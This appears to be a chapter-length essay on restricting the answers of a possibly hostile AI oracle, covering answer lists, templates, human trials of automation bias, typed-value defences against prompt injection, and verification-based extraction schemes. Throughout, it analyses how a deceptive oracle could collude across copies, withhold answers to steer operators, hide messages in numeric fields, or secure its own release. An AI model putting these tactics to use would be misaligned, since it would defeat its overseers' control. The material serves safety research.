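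People reading the oracle's answers should also decide beforehand what they will do if it answers "none of these". Otherwise they are likely to write a longer list or let the oracle explain itself, and both give it more freedom. Doing nothing for a year is safer. One entrant in *Contest* proposed a scheme with a setting for how much choice the oracle gets, and warned that raising the setting until the oracle answered would be disastrous if it could cooperate with itself across episodes.

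### Templates and rounding

A template lets the oracle give a more detailed answer without writing free text. Suppose engineers ask what is wrong with a pump. The oracle fills in one of eight parts, one of eight faults and one of eight repairs, then adds the percentage chance that the repair will work. The first three fields allow $8^3 = 512$ combinations, or nine bits. The rest depends on how finely the oracle can state the percentage:

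| Percentage field | Values | Permitted answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal place | 1,001 | 512,512 | 19.0 |
| Whole numbers | 101 | 51,712 | 15.7 |
| Nearest ten | 11 | 5,632 | 12.5 |
| No percentage | 1 | 512 | 9.0 |

Rounding a percentage from one decimal place to the nearest ten removes 6.5 bits, and the engineers lose little, since they would hardly treat 71.3% differently from 70%. A trusted program has to do the rounding before anyone sees the answer. An evenly spaced scale works poorly for rare disasters, because 0.1% and 4% both round to zero. Four bands, with boundaries at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, would be more useful to the engineers and take only two bits.

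Rounding does not remove large differences between forecasts. The startup founder's oracle could still choose between 10% and 90% if its answers were rounded to the nearest 10%, and those two forecasts decided her company's future.

An entry in *Contest* shows how quickly a template's possible answers multiply. The oracle would receive a list of elements and compounds and name up to seven of them, each with a percentage of no more than two significant figures. People would use this recipe to try to make a patentable material, and the oracle's reward would rise with the auction price. The two-figure rule allows an unlimited number of percentages unless the rules also set a smallest value, because even 0.0000037% has only two significant figures. With 1,000 substances on the list and whole percentages that add up to 100, a seven-ingredient recipe can still carry about 87 bits.

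A reply pointed out that the oracle could earn the most by inventing something obviously very dangerous and letting several governments bid to keep it from each other. Every ingredient on the list might be harmless on its own. Bleach and ammonia, for example, are both ordinary cleaning products, but they give off a toxic gas when mixed. The pump template has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The engineers could inspect all 24 parts, faults and repairs and find nothing wrong with any of them, but one of the 512 combinations could still be dangerous.

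Coarse answers can have another advantage when an opponent also reads them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* considers a defender and an attacker who both hear an AI system's advice, and proves that in some games revealing part of the truth helps only the defender, while revealing all of it does not. For example, suppose the system knows two unrelated facts about a bank. One is which of two alarms has a flat battery, which is useful only to the guards because thieves never enter that room. The other is which of two vans carries the money, which is useful only to thieves. A one-bit public answer about the alarms helps only the guards, but a two-bit answer covering both facts also helps the thieves.

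### Two oracles and one answer

If ten bits are too many to allow one oracle, Alice might try splitting the answer between two. Suppose she needs one of 1,024 answers and believes that some ten-bit message could get an oracle released but no five-bit message could. She asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can choose from only 32 messages, so each looks safe.

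But she cannot use either half, or reward either oracle, until she has read both. If the two halves together form the dangerous message, both oracles get the highest reward, so the first oracle gives the first five bits and the second gives the rest. They may manage this without communicating, since each can work out what the other stands to gain.

Armstrong's version has a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the others. The key is six bits long, so Alice limits each oracle to fewer than 32 possible answers. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the winning door and another for the second. A choice among ten digits can convey three bits, so the two answers together can carry all six bits of the key, and Alice has to hear both before she can open a door.

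His solution is to rearrange the doors so that Alice faces ten doors, each leading to ten more. A painted sign behind the correct first door shows that she is on the right track. She asks which first door to take, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the oracle its reward before asking about the next door. The first oracle's episode ends before the second question, so that oracle gains nothing by starting a message that another might finish.

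A small risk remains, which Armstrong's account does not mention. In the ten-bit case, suppose exactly one of the 1,024 messages is dangerous. The correct first half may match the start of that message, and then the second oracle can complete it. If the correct first half is unrelated to the dangerous message, the chance of a match is one in 32, so checking the first half reduces the chance of release from a near certainty to about 3%.

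The method needs questions that can be split into smaller ones, as in the example of the doors, so that each answer can be tested before the next question is asked. A plumber can test whether a leak is upstairs before asking which pipe it is in. The method doesn't work for a vaccine formula, because the first half can't be tested on its own.

### Asking which of two policies is better

Yampolskiy proposed a use for a list of two answers, the shortest possible, before Armstrong did. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he suggests asking only questions that people could answer without the machine. His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer that seem equally promising to her, each of which would take three years to test. The oracle tells her which to test first. If one of them works, an honest answer leads to the cure in three years and a hostile one in six, compared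 with an average of four and a half for a coin toss.

Yampolskiy argues that the answer only speeds things up and does not change the outcome, but three extra years of cancer deaths are surely a different outcome. His example does include a safeguard, because the scientist tests the second drug if the first one fails. A lie would therefore delay her, but she would find out about it.

Now suppose a government asks which of two policies on advanced AI would be better for the world. The list is as short as in the cancer case and people wrote both options. Let $D$ be how much better the world would go under the better policy, $h$ the probability that the oracle names that policy and $q$ the probability that the government would have chosen it unaided. If the government follows the oracle, its expected gain is

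$$(h - q)\,D.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of bits. If the government would have been right 70% of the time, it gains $0.3D$ from a perfect oracle and loses $0.7D$ from one that always names the worse policy. A more competent government has less to gain from asking and more to lose. $D$ is extremely large if the choice is between a good future and a ruined one.

The reward does not make the design safe either. A research funder can pay for a second project and compare the results, but there is only one world to try a policy on. One entrant in *Contest* proposed that the oracle choose the action with the best consequences from a list written by humans, and that judges score the results later. Another participant described a failure in which a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle does better by recommending a different action,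 because the hostile AI then takes over and gives it the maximum reward. This can all happen within a single episode, and neither action has to look suspicious. A commenter in the same discussion warned readers not to let the oracle "control you with a single bit".

A government could limit the damage by asking only about policies it would be content to choose between by tossing a coin. That makes $D$ small, but it also makes the benefit of asking small. Where a policy works on a local scale, the government could instead assign the two versions at random across forty towns and see which does better. The oracle would then be useful before the trial, for picking the two most promising candidates from a long list.

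## Experiments on restricted answers from AI systems

The formula $(h - q)D$ for a government choosing between two policies assumes that the government follows the oracle's advice. Real readers sometimes overrule an answer, and researchers can use ordinary AI systems to measure how often. They have given people short answers, some deliberately wrong, and counted how many decisions changed. Other experiments restrict the format of messages between two programs, or test how much accuracy a language model loses when it must answer in a fixed form.

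### How far a short answer moves an expert

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating breast findings. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

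Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Specifying one of five such categories takes only 2.3 bits.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine the help from the first with the harm from the second. At those rates, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right. The AI would have lowered the accuracy of anyone who could score higher than that unaided.

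A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks.

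Influence is defined by comparing what happens under two permitted answers to the same question. The closest match to this definition is a trial with 20 radiology residents, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Each of 15 invented breast cases had two versions, one with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that agreed with expert opinion and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of any given case. A brief interpretation accompanied the percentage, so the answer was slightly more than a number.

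Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3% of the time with the good estimate and 45.3% with the bad one. When the invented patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 decisions) to 48% (12 of 25). Residents in their last two years, who saw the same answers in the same format, hardly changed, going from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Experience protected radiologists much less in the mammography experiment, where even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right after a wrong suggestion. This may be because the residents read descriptions of the findings, which an expert could easily compare with the AI's estimate. The groups of residents were also small, with ten in each.

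The results from beginners are probably more relevant to an oracle. People would consult a superhuman oracle about questions they can't answer well themselves, so even a leading specialist would often be in a beginner's position.

The trials may also understate what a hostile oracle could do. An attentive reader could notice 12 errors in 40 answers, but could not detect an oracle that lied only once, on the most important question.

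### What an explanation adds

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent prose would make people trust AI systems even more, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested it with 320 members of the public in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant saw a table of facts about a person and a one-bit prediction by the language model GPT-4o, such as whether a student would pass a course. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether they had chosen correctly.

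People followed the model's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation. An extremely persuasive explanation worked less well, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. None of the explanations measurably improved participants' accuracy, although the model was right in roughly 70% of cases. In an analysis they had not planned, Marusich and colleagues found that people also followed wrong predictions more often, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions.

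The difference was even smaller in a second experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But explanations slightly increased how often people responded appropriately overall, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

Radiologists seem to have benefited more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working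 alone, a statistically significant gain. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The list of five diagnoses did badly because the radiologists trusted it too much. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single diagnosis and 30% for a wrong diagnosis with reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. People who write an answer list for an oracle could likewise forget that the truth may not be on it.

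This trial is limited evidence about bare labels, partly because the "single diagnosis" averaged 63 words, some of which restated the case. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and it was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of showing its reasoning was no longer significant.

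Even so, an expert can plausibly find the mistake in an honest chain of reasoning, while a member of the public reading a short justification may only feel reassured. Both trials used explanations that weren't meant to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, who found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Readers therefore have a reason to ask for an oracle's reasoning if they doubt only its accuracy, but to refuse it if they distrust its intentions.

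### Long conversations and short answers

Conversation gives an AI system far more room to persuade than a restricted answer does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model further to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these gains to the models' ability to find information quickly and use it strategically. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

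In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI persuaded people more effectively than human experts, who included top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

These results are hard to compare with the radiology trials because the conversation studies measured changes of opinion on contested issues, while the radiologists' answers were right or wrong. But the two kinds of influence presumably work differently. A model in conversation can bring up facts, answer objections and change the subject, whereas a label influences people only through what they already believe about its source, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions.

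A short answer can still be false, as in the example of the dam, but it keeps the oracle to the question the reader asked. An oracle that can only name a BI-RADS category for a mammogram can't also argue for its own release.

Readers can protect themselves to some extent by writing down their own answer first. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did this. When the AI then disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not very well. The precaution may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues mention research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given early, but did little once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

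### Typed values as a defence for software

Engineers can control an answer's effects more precisely when the reader is a program. The main work on this concerns prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, an agent reading a bug report may obey a hidden instruction to add a malicious file.

One defence uses two language models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take any action, while a privileged model takes actions without access to the text. In the strict version, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model gets no information about what the text contains, so it can't do tasks like fixing a bug described in a report.

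*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the quarantined model can pass on typed values (whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and items from a list that the designer has checked) but not free text. This is much like a low-bandwidth oracle or a template, with a program reading the answers. A successful injection gives the quarantined model an attacker's goals.

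The experiments used three agents, each built with and without the defence. The first shops online, and its quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The second arranges meetings by email and reduces the other person's messages to a list of one-hour time slots. The third repairs software. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on a category of bug, an estimate of the repair's size, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

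| Agent | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, typed values | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Jacob and colleagues measured task completion without an attack. Using typed values did not reduce completion in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots cover nearly everything the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Bug reports often include an explanation in ordinary language of what the program should have done, and the template had no field for that. Designing the template also took a lot of trial and error on a separate set of bugs.

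The zeros are convincing for this attack. An instruction to create a new file can't get through a field that holds only a line number, however the attacker words it. The defence works because the privileged model processes each value as a time slot or a number and does not decode hidden messages from it. The protection does not come from limiting the number of bits, since the calendar has 63 time slots and an ordered list of just five allows about a billion different messages.

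An unlimited whole number is riskier than it looks, because with enough digits it could encode a paragraph, two digits to a letter, and a privileged model that detected the pattern might decode it. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short to prevent this sort of decoding. Capping every number would be an equally simple precaution.

Typed values also do not ensure that the answers are true. Jacob and colleagues state that an attacker could still cause the quarantined model to pass on misleading values, and they treat such attacks as out of scope. The shopping agent has some protection because it uses the median score. If ten reviews score 9 and a poisoned one scores 0, the median is still 9. The bug-fixing agent has no equivalent protection. A hijacked quarantined model could point to a working security check and classify it as "incorrect conditional logic", and the privileged model might then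 remove the check.

An oracle's designers should worry most about that kind of attack. The tests used one fixed injected text for each agent, written to make an undefended agent obey a command. A hostile oracle would know which values it could send and look for the most damaging combination.

### The cost of a strict format

The bug-fixing agent lost accuracy because information did not reach the model that needed it. A format might also make a model reason less well. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, mostly because businesses need language models to produce output that other software can read.

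Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared plain text with formats such as JSON, which arranges an answer in named fields. On school mathematics problems, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text and 74.7% when the instructions asked for JSON. When the instructions also specified the fields, it scored 49.3%. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so formatting errors don't explain the drop.

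Part of the reason for such losses was the order in which the model wrote its response. In a puzzle about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly in a mode that guarantees valid JSON. Tam and colleagues found that every response gave the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model produced its answer before working through the problem. In classification tasks, where it had to choose from a fixed list, the JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better. One of these tasks was choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, which is very close to what a low-bandwidth oracle does.

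Kurt disputed the conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, published on the website of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. According to later researchers, Kurt objected that the comparison between restricted and unrestricted answers was unfair. Kurt worked for the company, which had an interest in the result, but later experiments support much of the criticism.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. The usual way to enforce a format is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software blocks any token that would break the format's rules. In six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered them by 1.6. For three of the four commercial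 models they tested, asking for a format barely lowered scores.

Enforcement can still greatly reduce performance in some cases. One of those three models, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced it to use XML, another structured format. It filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem instead of solving it.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found much larger losses in some commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON, although Lee and colleagues had found no loss in the same model. The two results are compatible because the formats differed. Fan's format required separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach and checked steps, and Haiku often reached its length limit before finishing. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than reasoning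 and an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, showed no measurable loss with Fan's long format. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on competition problems, or seven answers out of 133.

The test most relevant to an oracle left no room for reasoning. Fan required GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through function calling, which passes values directly to another program. The model answered without working through the problem first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

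### Why blocking invalid answers can help

The format itself can even improve accuracy once the reasoning is complete. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this under simple conditions. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the correct answer $y^*$ consists of $T$ tokens. At step $t$, let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens, assuming that it has written the correct answer so far. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability of the correct answer to

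$$\Pr\nolimits_C(y^*) = \frac{\Pr(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the correct answer's probability stays the same or rises if the format permits that answer. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on the right entry in an answer list, 10% on wrong entries and 30% on things not on the list. Blocking the last group raises the chance of a right answer to about 86%.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues agree with the proof. They tested eleven models and found that, with the same instructions and format, accuracy was at least as high with enforcement as without it. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers. For instance, in a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the software allowed only those thousand answers, which is in effect a ten-bit answer list.

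Restricting the answers can hide what the model doesn't know. In the example, the chance of a wrong entry also rises, from 10% to 14%. If the blocked 30% consisted of attempts to say that the question made no sense, the software has turned doubt into definite answers. Adding "none of these" to the allowed answers would avoid this.

### Reasoning in private and releasing only the answer

These results suggest an obvious arrangement, in which the model reasons in whatever form it likes and the format applies only to the final answer. Fan tested a version of this by asking models to solve each problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON:

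| Model | Ordinary language only | JSON while reasoning | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Haiku and GPT-4o mini recovered 80% and 87% of what they had lost. Lee and colleagues got similar results from two methods. Writing a free answer and reformatting it in a second pass significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made two worse. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad improved 43 and made 11 worse. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-pass method in which the model writes freely until it produces a particular token, which switches the restrictions on.

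This works because a language model does much of its calculation by writing. It performs a limited amount of computation for each token and uses the tokens it has already written to produce the next. If the first token must be "yes" or "no", it has to answer a hard question in one step. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that models restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning beforehand, can solve only a narrow class of problems. They also found that 71% of answers in a required format were shorter than the same model's free answers. The models changed correct answers to wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

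A low-bandwidth oracle can still reason privately at length. Even if it writes a million words of reasoning, the reader receives only five bits, as long as a trusted program discards those words and releases one entry from a list of 32. The program should also release the answer at a fixed time so that its timing reveals nothing.

The arrangement fails if a person reads the scratchpad, because it then becomes an unrestricted text answer, and a hostile oracle would write it with that reader in mind. Yet people have reasons to read it. Spitzer's radiologists did best when they could follow the model's steps, and engineers may hope to catch an oracle that is planning something harmful. As a compromise, a second model can read the scratchpad and report only a typed value. The bug-fixing agent already uses a similar method, in which a judge that has seen the untrusted report compares three repair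 plans and passes on only the number of the best one. The second model could be misled by the text, which would make its verdict worthless, but people would have received only a few extra bits.

The accuracy tests measured competence, and none involved a deceptive model. Private reasoning should also help a hostile oracle, because it can find the most harmful entry in a list as well as the correct one. The $|L| \cdot p$ bound already accounts for this, but a reader who relies on the oracle's past accuracy does not.

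## Checked problems: one-bit verdicts and answers fixed by the question

Readers don't have to rely on an oracle's past accuracy if a simple program can check its answer. A mathematical proof that takes years to find may take only minutes to check, and the same is true of solutions to many engineering problems once somebody has specified the requirements exactly. Christiano's essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* builds a scheme on this fact. It assumes the worst case, an oracle far cleverer than its operators and determined to destroy them.

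### A verdict without the proof

The oracle gives its proof of a theorem to the timed filter already described. A checker inside the filter tests the proof, the filter then discards it, and the operators see only "found" or "not found".

The oracle can't fake a "found", because only a valid proof produces one. If it has no proof, nothing it writes changes the verdict. If it has one, its only choice is whether to hand it over. To discourage withholding, the operators promise a reward for "found" and a punishment for "not found". Christiano imagines an AI that cares only about whether somebody presses its reward button before its punishment button. The operators shut the AI down after one question and press the button that matches the verdict. He thinks people could keep this promise, since they can consider both outcomes beforehand.

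An oracle that tries honestly and fails is also punished, even if no proof exists. This is harsh, but it does not weaken the incentive, because that oracle had no way to succeed.

One commenter objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. Others replied that he had confused checking a proof with finding one. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can settle every mathematical statement, but a checker only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows from earlier steps, which is far easier.

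A checker can still have bugs, and the formal version of a question can differ from what the reader meant. Mathematicians had to rule out both problems in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that checks confirmed the code stated the hypothesis correctly and did not exploit a loophole in the software. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) names three independent checkers, written in three programming languages, that accepted the proof.

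A filter could take the same precaution and report "found" only if several checkers agree. It would also need a long time limit. The original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, so a filter with the ten-minute limit in Christiano's example would have reported "not found" for a correct proof.

### Recovering a solution that nobody selected

Often the reader wants the solution itself, not just confirmation that one exists. If the filter let the solution through, the oracle could again choose freely among all valid solutions. Christiano proposed reconstructing the solution from many one-bit verdicts, with a fresh copy of the oracle for each question.

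Suppose the solutions are strings of binary digits, and the checker would accept exactly three: 0110, 1001 and 1011. An oracle that could send one directly would have about 1.6 bits of free choice. Instead, the operators ask for a solution one digit long, then two, then three, and get "not found" each time. At four digits they get "found". Next they ask for a four-digit solution that begins with 0. If a copy finds one, they keep the 0. If not, they conclude that the solution begins with 1. They work out the remaining digits the same way, one at a time.

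| Digits found so far | Question to honest copies | Verdict | Question when copies steer to 1011 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Begins with 0? | Found | Begins with 0? | Not found (false) |
| One | Begins with 00? | Not found | Begins with 10? | Found |
| Two | Begins with 010? | Not found | Begins with 100? | Not found (false) |
| Three | Is it 0110? | Found | Is it 1010? | Not found |
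| Result | | 0110 | | 1011 |

If every copy is honest, the search always ends at the numerically first solution, so the rules determine the result rather than the oracle. Steering the search to 1011 takes two false failures, because one copy must withhold 0110 and another must withhold 1001. Each of these copies is punished when it could have been rewarded.

The operators should also run the finished string through the checker. If copies falsely failed on both 0 and 10, the search would move to strings beginning with 11, none of which is valid, and the final check would reveal that a copy had withheld a solution. The check would not reveal that copies had steered the search to 1011.

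In practice, "first in order" means the first solution that the copies can find. A weak oracle might miss 0110 and, while answering honestly, lead the operators to 1001. Christiano admits that this makes it hard to define the sense in which the oracle has no influence. Asking for a proof that no shorter solution exists seldom helps, because trying every shorter string becomes infeasible at around 70 binary digits.

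The search is also extremely slow. Anthropic researchers later shortened the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines. If we guess that each line has 50 characters and each character takes eight binary digits, the proof is about 30 million binary digits long. Recovering them at ten minutes per question would take nearly 580 years.

### Random constraints

Christiano's essay also describes a much faster method, which could recover a solution a trillion digits long in about 80 questions. The method uses an idea from complexity theory usually credited to Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. The operators add random requirements until only one solution meets them all, then let that solution through the filter.

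Under each requirement, the digits at some randomly chosen positions must add up to an even number, or to an odd one. Any given string has a 50% chance of meeting it. In the small example, requiring the first and third digits to have an odd sum rules out 1011. Requiring the first, second and fourth to have an even sum rules out 0110. Only 1001 is left, so the oracle can send 1001 or nothing.

If there are $N$ solutions and the operators add $k$ requirements, the expected number left is

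$$\frac{N}{2^k}.$$

With a million solutions, ten requirements leave about 977, fifteen leave about 31 and twenty leave about one. The operators don't know the number of solutions, $N$, so they search for the right number of requirements, $k$. They start in the middle of the possible range and halve it with each verdict, which takes about 40 questions for a solution a trillion digits long. Finding the solution's length takes another 40, and only the last copy of the oracle is allowed to send text.

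The requirements leave one solution on average, but the actual number varies. If each solution survives or fails independently, there is a 37% chance that none is left, a 37% chance that one is left, and a 26% chance that two or more are left, which lets the last copy choose between them. Seven more requirements would nearly remove that choice, because only 0.4% of the attempts that left any solution would leave more than one. However, more than 99% of all attempts would leave none.

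When an attempt fails, the natural response is to try again with new requirements, but this gives the oracle back some of its choice. Suppose a single copy handles all the attempts and is rewarded if any of them succeeds. If only a harmless solution meets the requirements, a hostile copy can withhold it and wait for an attempt where only a harmful one does. The operators can't tell whether the copy withheld a solution or no solution met the requirements.

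If a share $h$ of all solutions is harmful, an average of $\lambda$ solutions survive each attempt, and the operators allow $T$ attempts, the chance that a harmful solution ever survives is at most $T\lambda h$. An honest copy fails all $T$ attempts with probability of about $e^{-T\lambda}$, so $T\lambda$ has to be about 4.6 for it to have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A hostile copy can therefore raise the risk from about $h$, the risk of a random solution, to at most $4.6h$. If one solution in a thousand is harmful, that upper limit is 0.46%.

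This limit holds only if the operators fix $T$ in advance and keep to it. If they continue until a solution passes the check, a patient oracle can wait indefinitely for a harmful one.

Withholding does more damage while the operators are still looking for $k$. Suppose there are a million solutions, each 64 digits long, and the operators ask whether a copy can find one that meets 32 requirements. The copy truthfully reports that it can't. They try 16 requirements, which about 15 solutions meet, but that copy withholds and reports failure. Later copies report success at 8, falsely report failure at 12, report success at 10 and falsely report failure at 11, so the operators settle on 10. The last copy can now choose among about 977 solutions. Three copies gave up their rewards to give it these ten or so bits of free choice. Steering the digit-by-digit search to one particular solution out of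 a million would take about ten such sacrifices on average, so the faster method depends more heavily on every copy preferring its own reward.

### Whether copies would make sacrifices for each other

Commenters soon disputed the assumption that no copy would accept punishment to help the others. The copies might coordinate without communicating, like two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message. They could all choose an obvious target, such as the first proof in the ordering that contains a certain threat, and withhold their answers whenever the search would lead anywhere else.

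Christiano replied that he would be happy to let the copies talk. His scheme relied on their having nothing to offer each other. A copy gains by withholding only if

$$qV > L,$$

where $L$ is what the punishment costs it, $V$ is what a released AI could later do for it and $q$ is the chance that the plan works. If the copy cares above all about which button its operators press first, then by the time any AI is free it is too late to help, and $V$ is effectively zero.

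This condition is demanding, and an AI that wanted its reward button pressed as often as possible would not meet it. If a released successor could press the button a billion times, a one-in-a-million chance of release would be worth a thousand presses, which would easily outweigh one punishment. Christiano considered destroying all information about each copy's goals so that no later AI could know how to reward it, but he thought this completely impractical.

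Even an AI with the right goal might behave unexpectedly. A commenter suggested that it might hope to undo its punishment after taking over. Christiano suggested that the AI might suspect it was a simulation, and that somebody would press the real reward button only if the simulated AI did not press its own.

A later comment added a problem about bargaining. Before a copy starts searching, it doesn't know whether it will find a solution or fail and be punished anyway. In the honest search for 0110, two of the last four copies fail through no fault of their own. Copies might therefore commit to a joint plan before they search, as homeowners buy insurance before anyone knows whose house will burn down. If a plan needs three of 80 copies to withhold, each has a 3.75% chance of being one of them. The plan is then attractive if each copy would accept a 3.75% chance of punishment in exchange for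 an escape. Copies that care only about the first button wouldn't, because they place no value on an escape. It is also unclear whether a copy would keep to the plan once it had found a solution.

Christiano eventually wrote under his own essay, "This scheme doesn't work." In a note added to the text, he credited remarks by Wei Dai and another commenter. He also thought he had not defined the problem precisely enough.

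The argument about incentives fails. A "found" from the filter still shows that a valid proof exists, whatever the copies' goals, but the operators can no longer be sure that the solution they recovered was not selected by the copies. In the worst case, the copies can choose among all $N$ valid solutions, as a single oracle could if it sent one directly. This matters only if some of those solutions are harmful.

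### Proving that no solution exists

A copy can steer the search by withholding because the operators take "not found" to mean that nothing is there and move to the other branch. If the oracle had to prove that a branch was empty, withholding would only stop the search. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 essay that builds on Christiano's ideas, proposes using interactive proofs for such proofs of emptiness.

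Christiano's filter handles problems in the complexity class NP. When the answer to such a problem is "yes", a program can quickly check evidence for it, such as the solution itself, but a "no" may have no comparable evidence. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, choosing some questions at random.

For example, suppose the question is whether two network diagrams are the same apart from the labels on their points. The prover can easily prove a "yes" by showing which labels correspond. For a "no", the verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which diagram it started from. If the diagrams differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled version gives no clue and the prover has to guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20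 times in a row.

The general result, known as IP = PSPACE, is that interactive proofs can settle exactly those yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One of these problems is whether any valid string begins with a given sequence of digits.

The method turns counting into algebra. Suppose a hostile copy reports that none of the three valid strings begins with 0. If the remaining digits are $b$, $c$ and $d$, the product $b\,c\,(1-d)$ equals 1 for 0110 and 0 for every other string beginning with 0. Summing it over all eight strings that begin with 0 therefore gives how many of them are valid. The true total is 1, but the copy reports 0.

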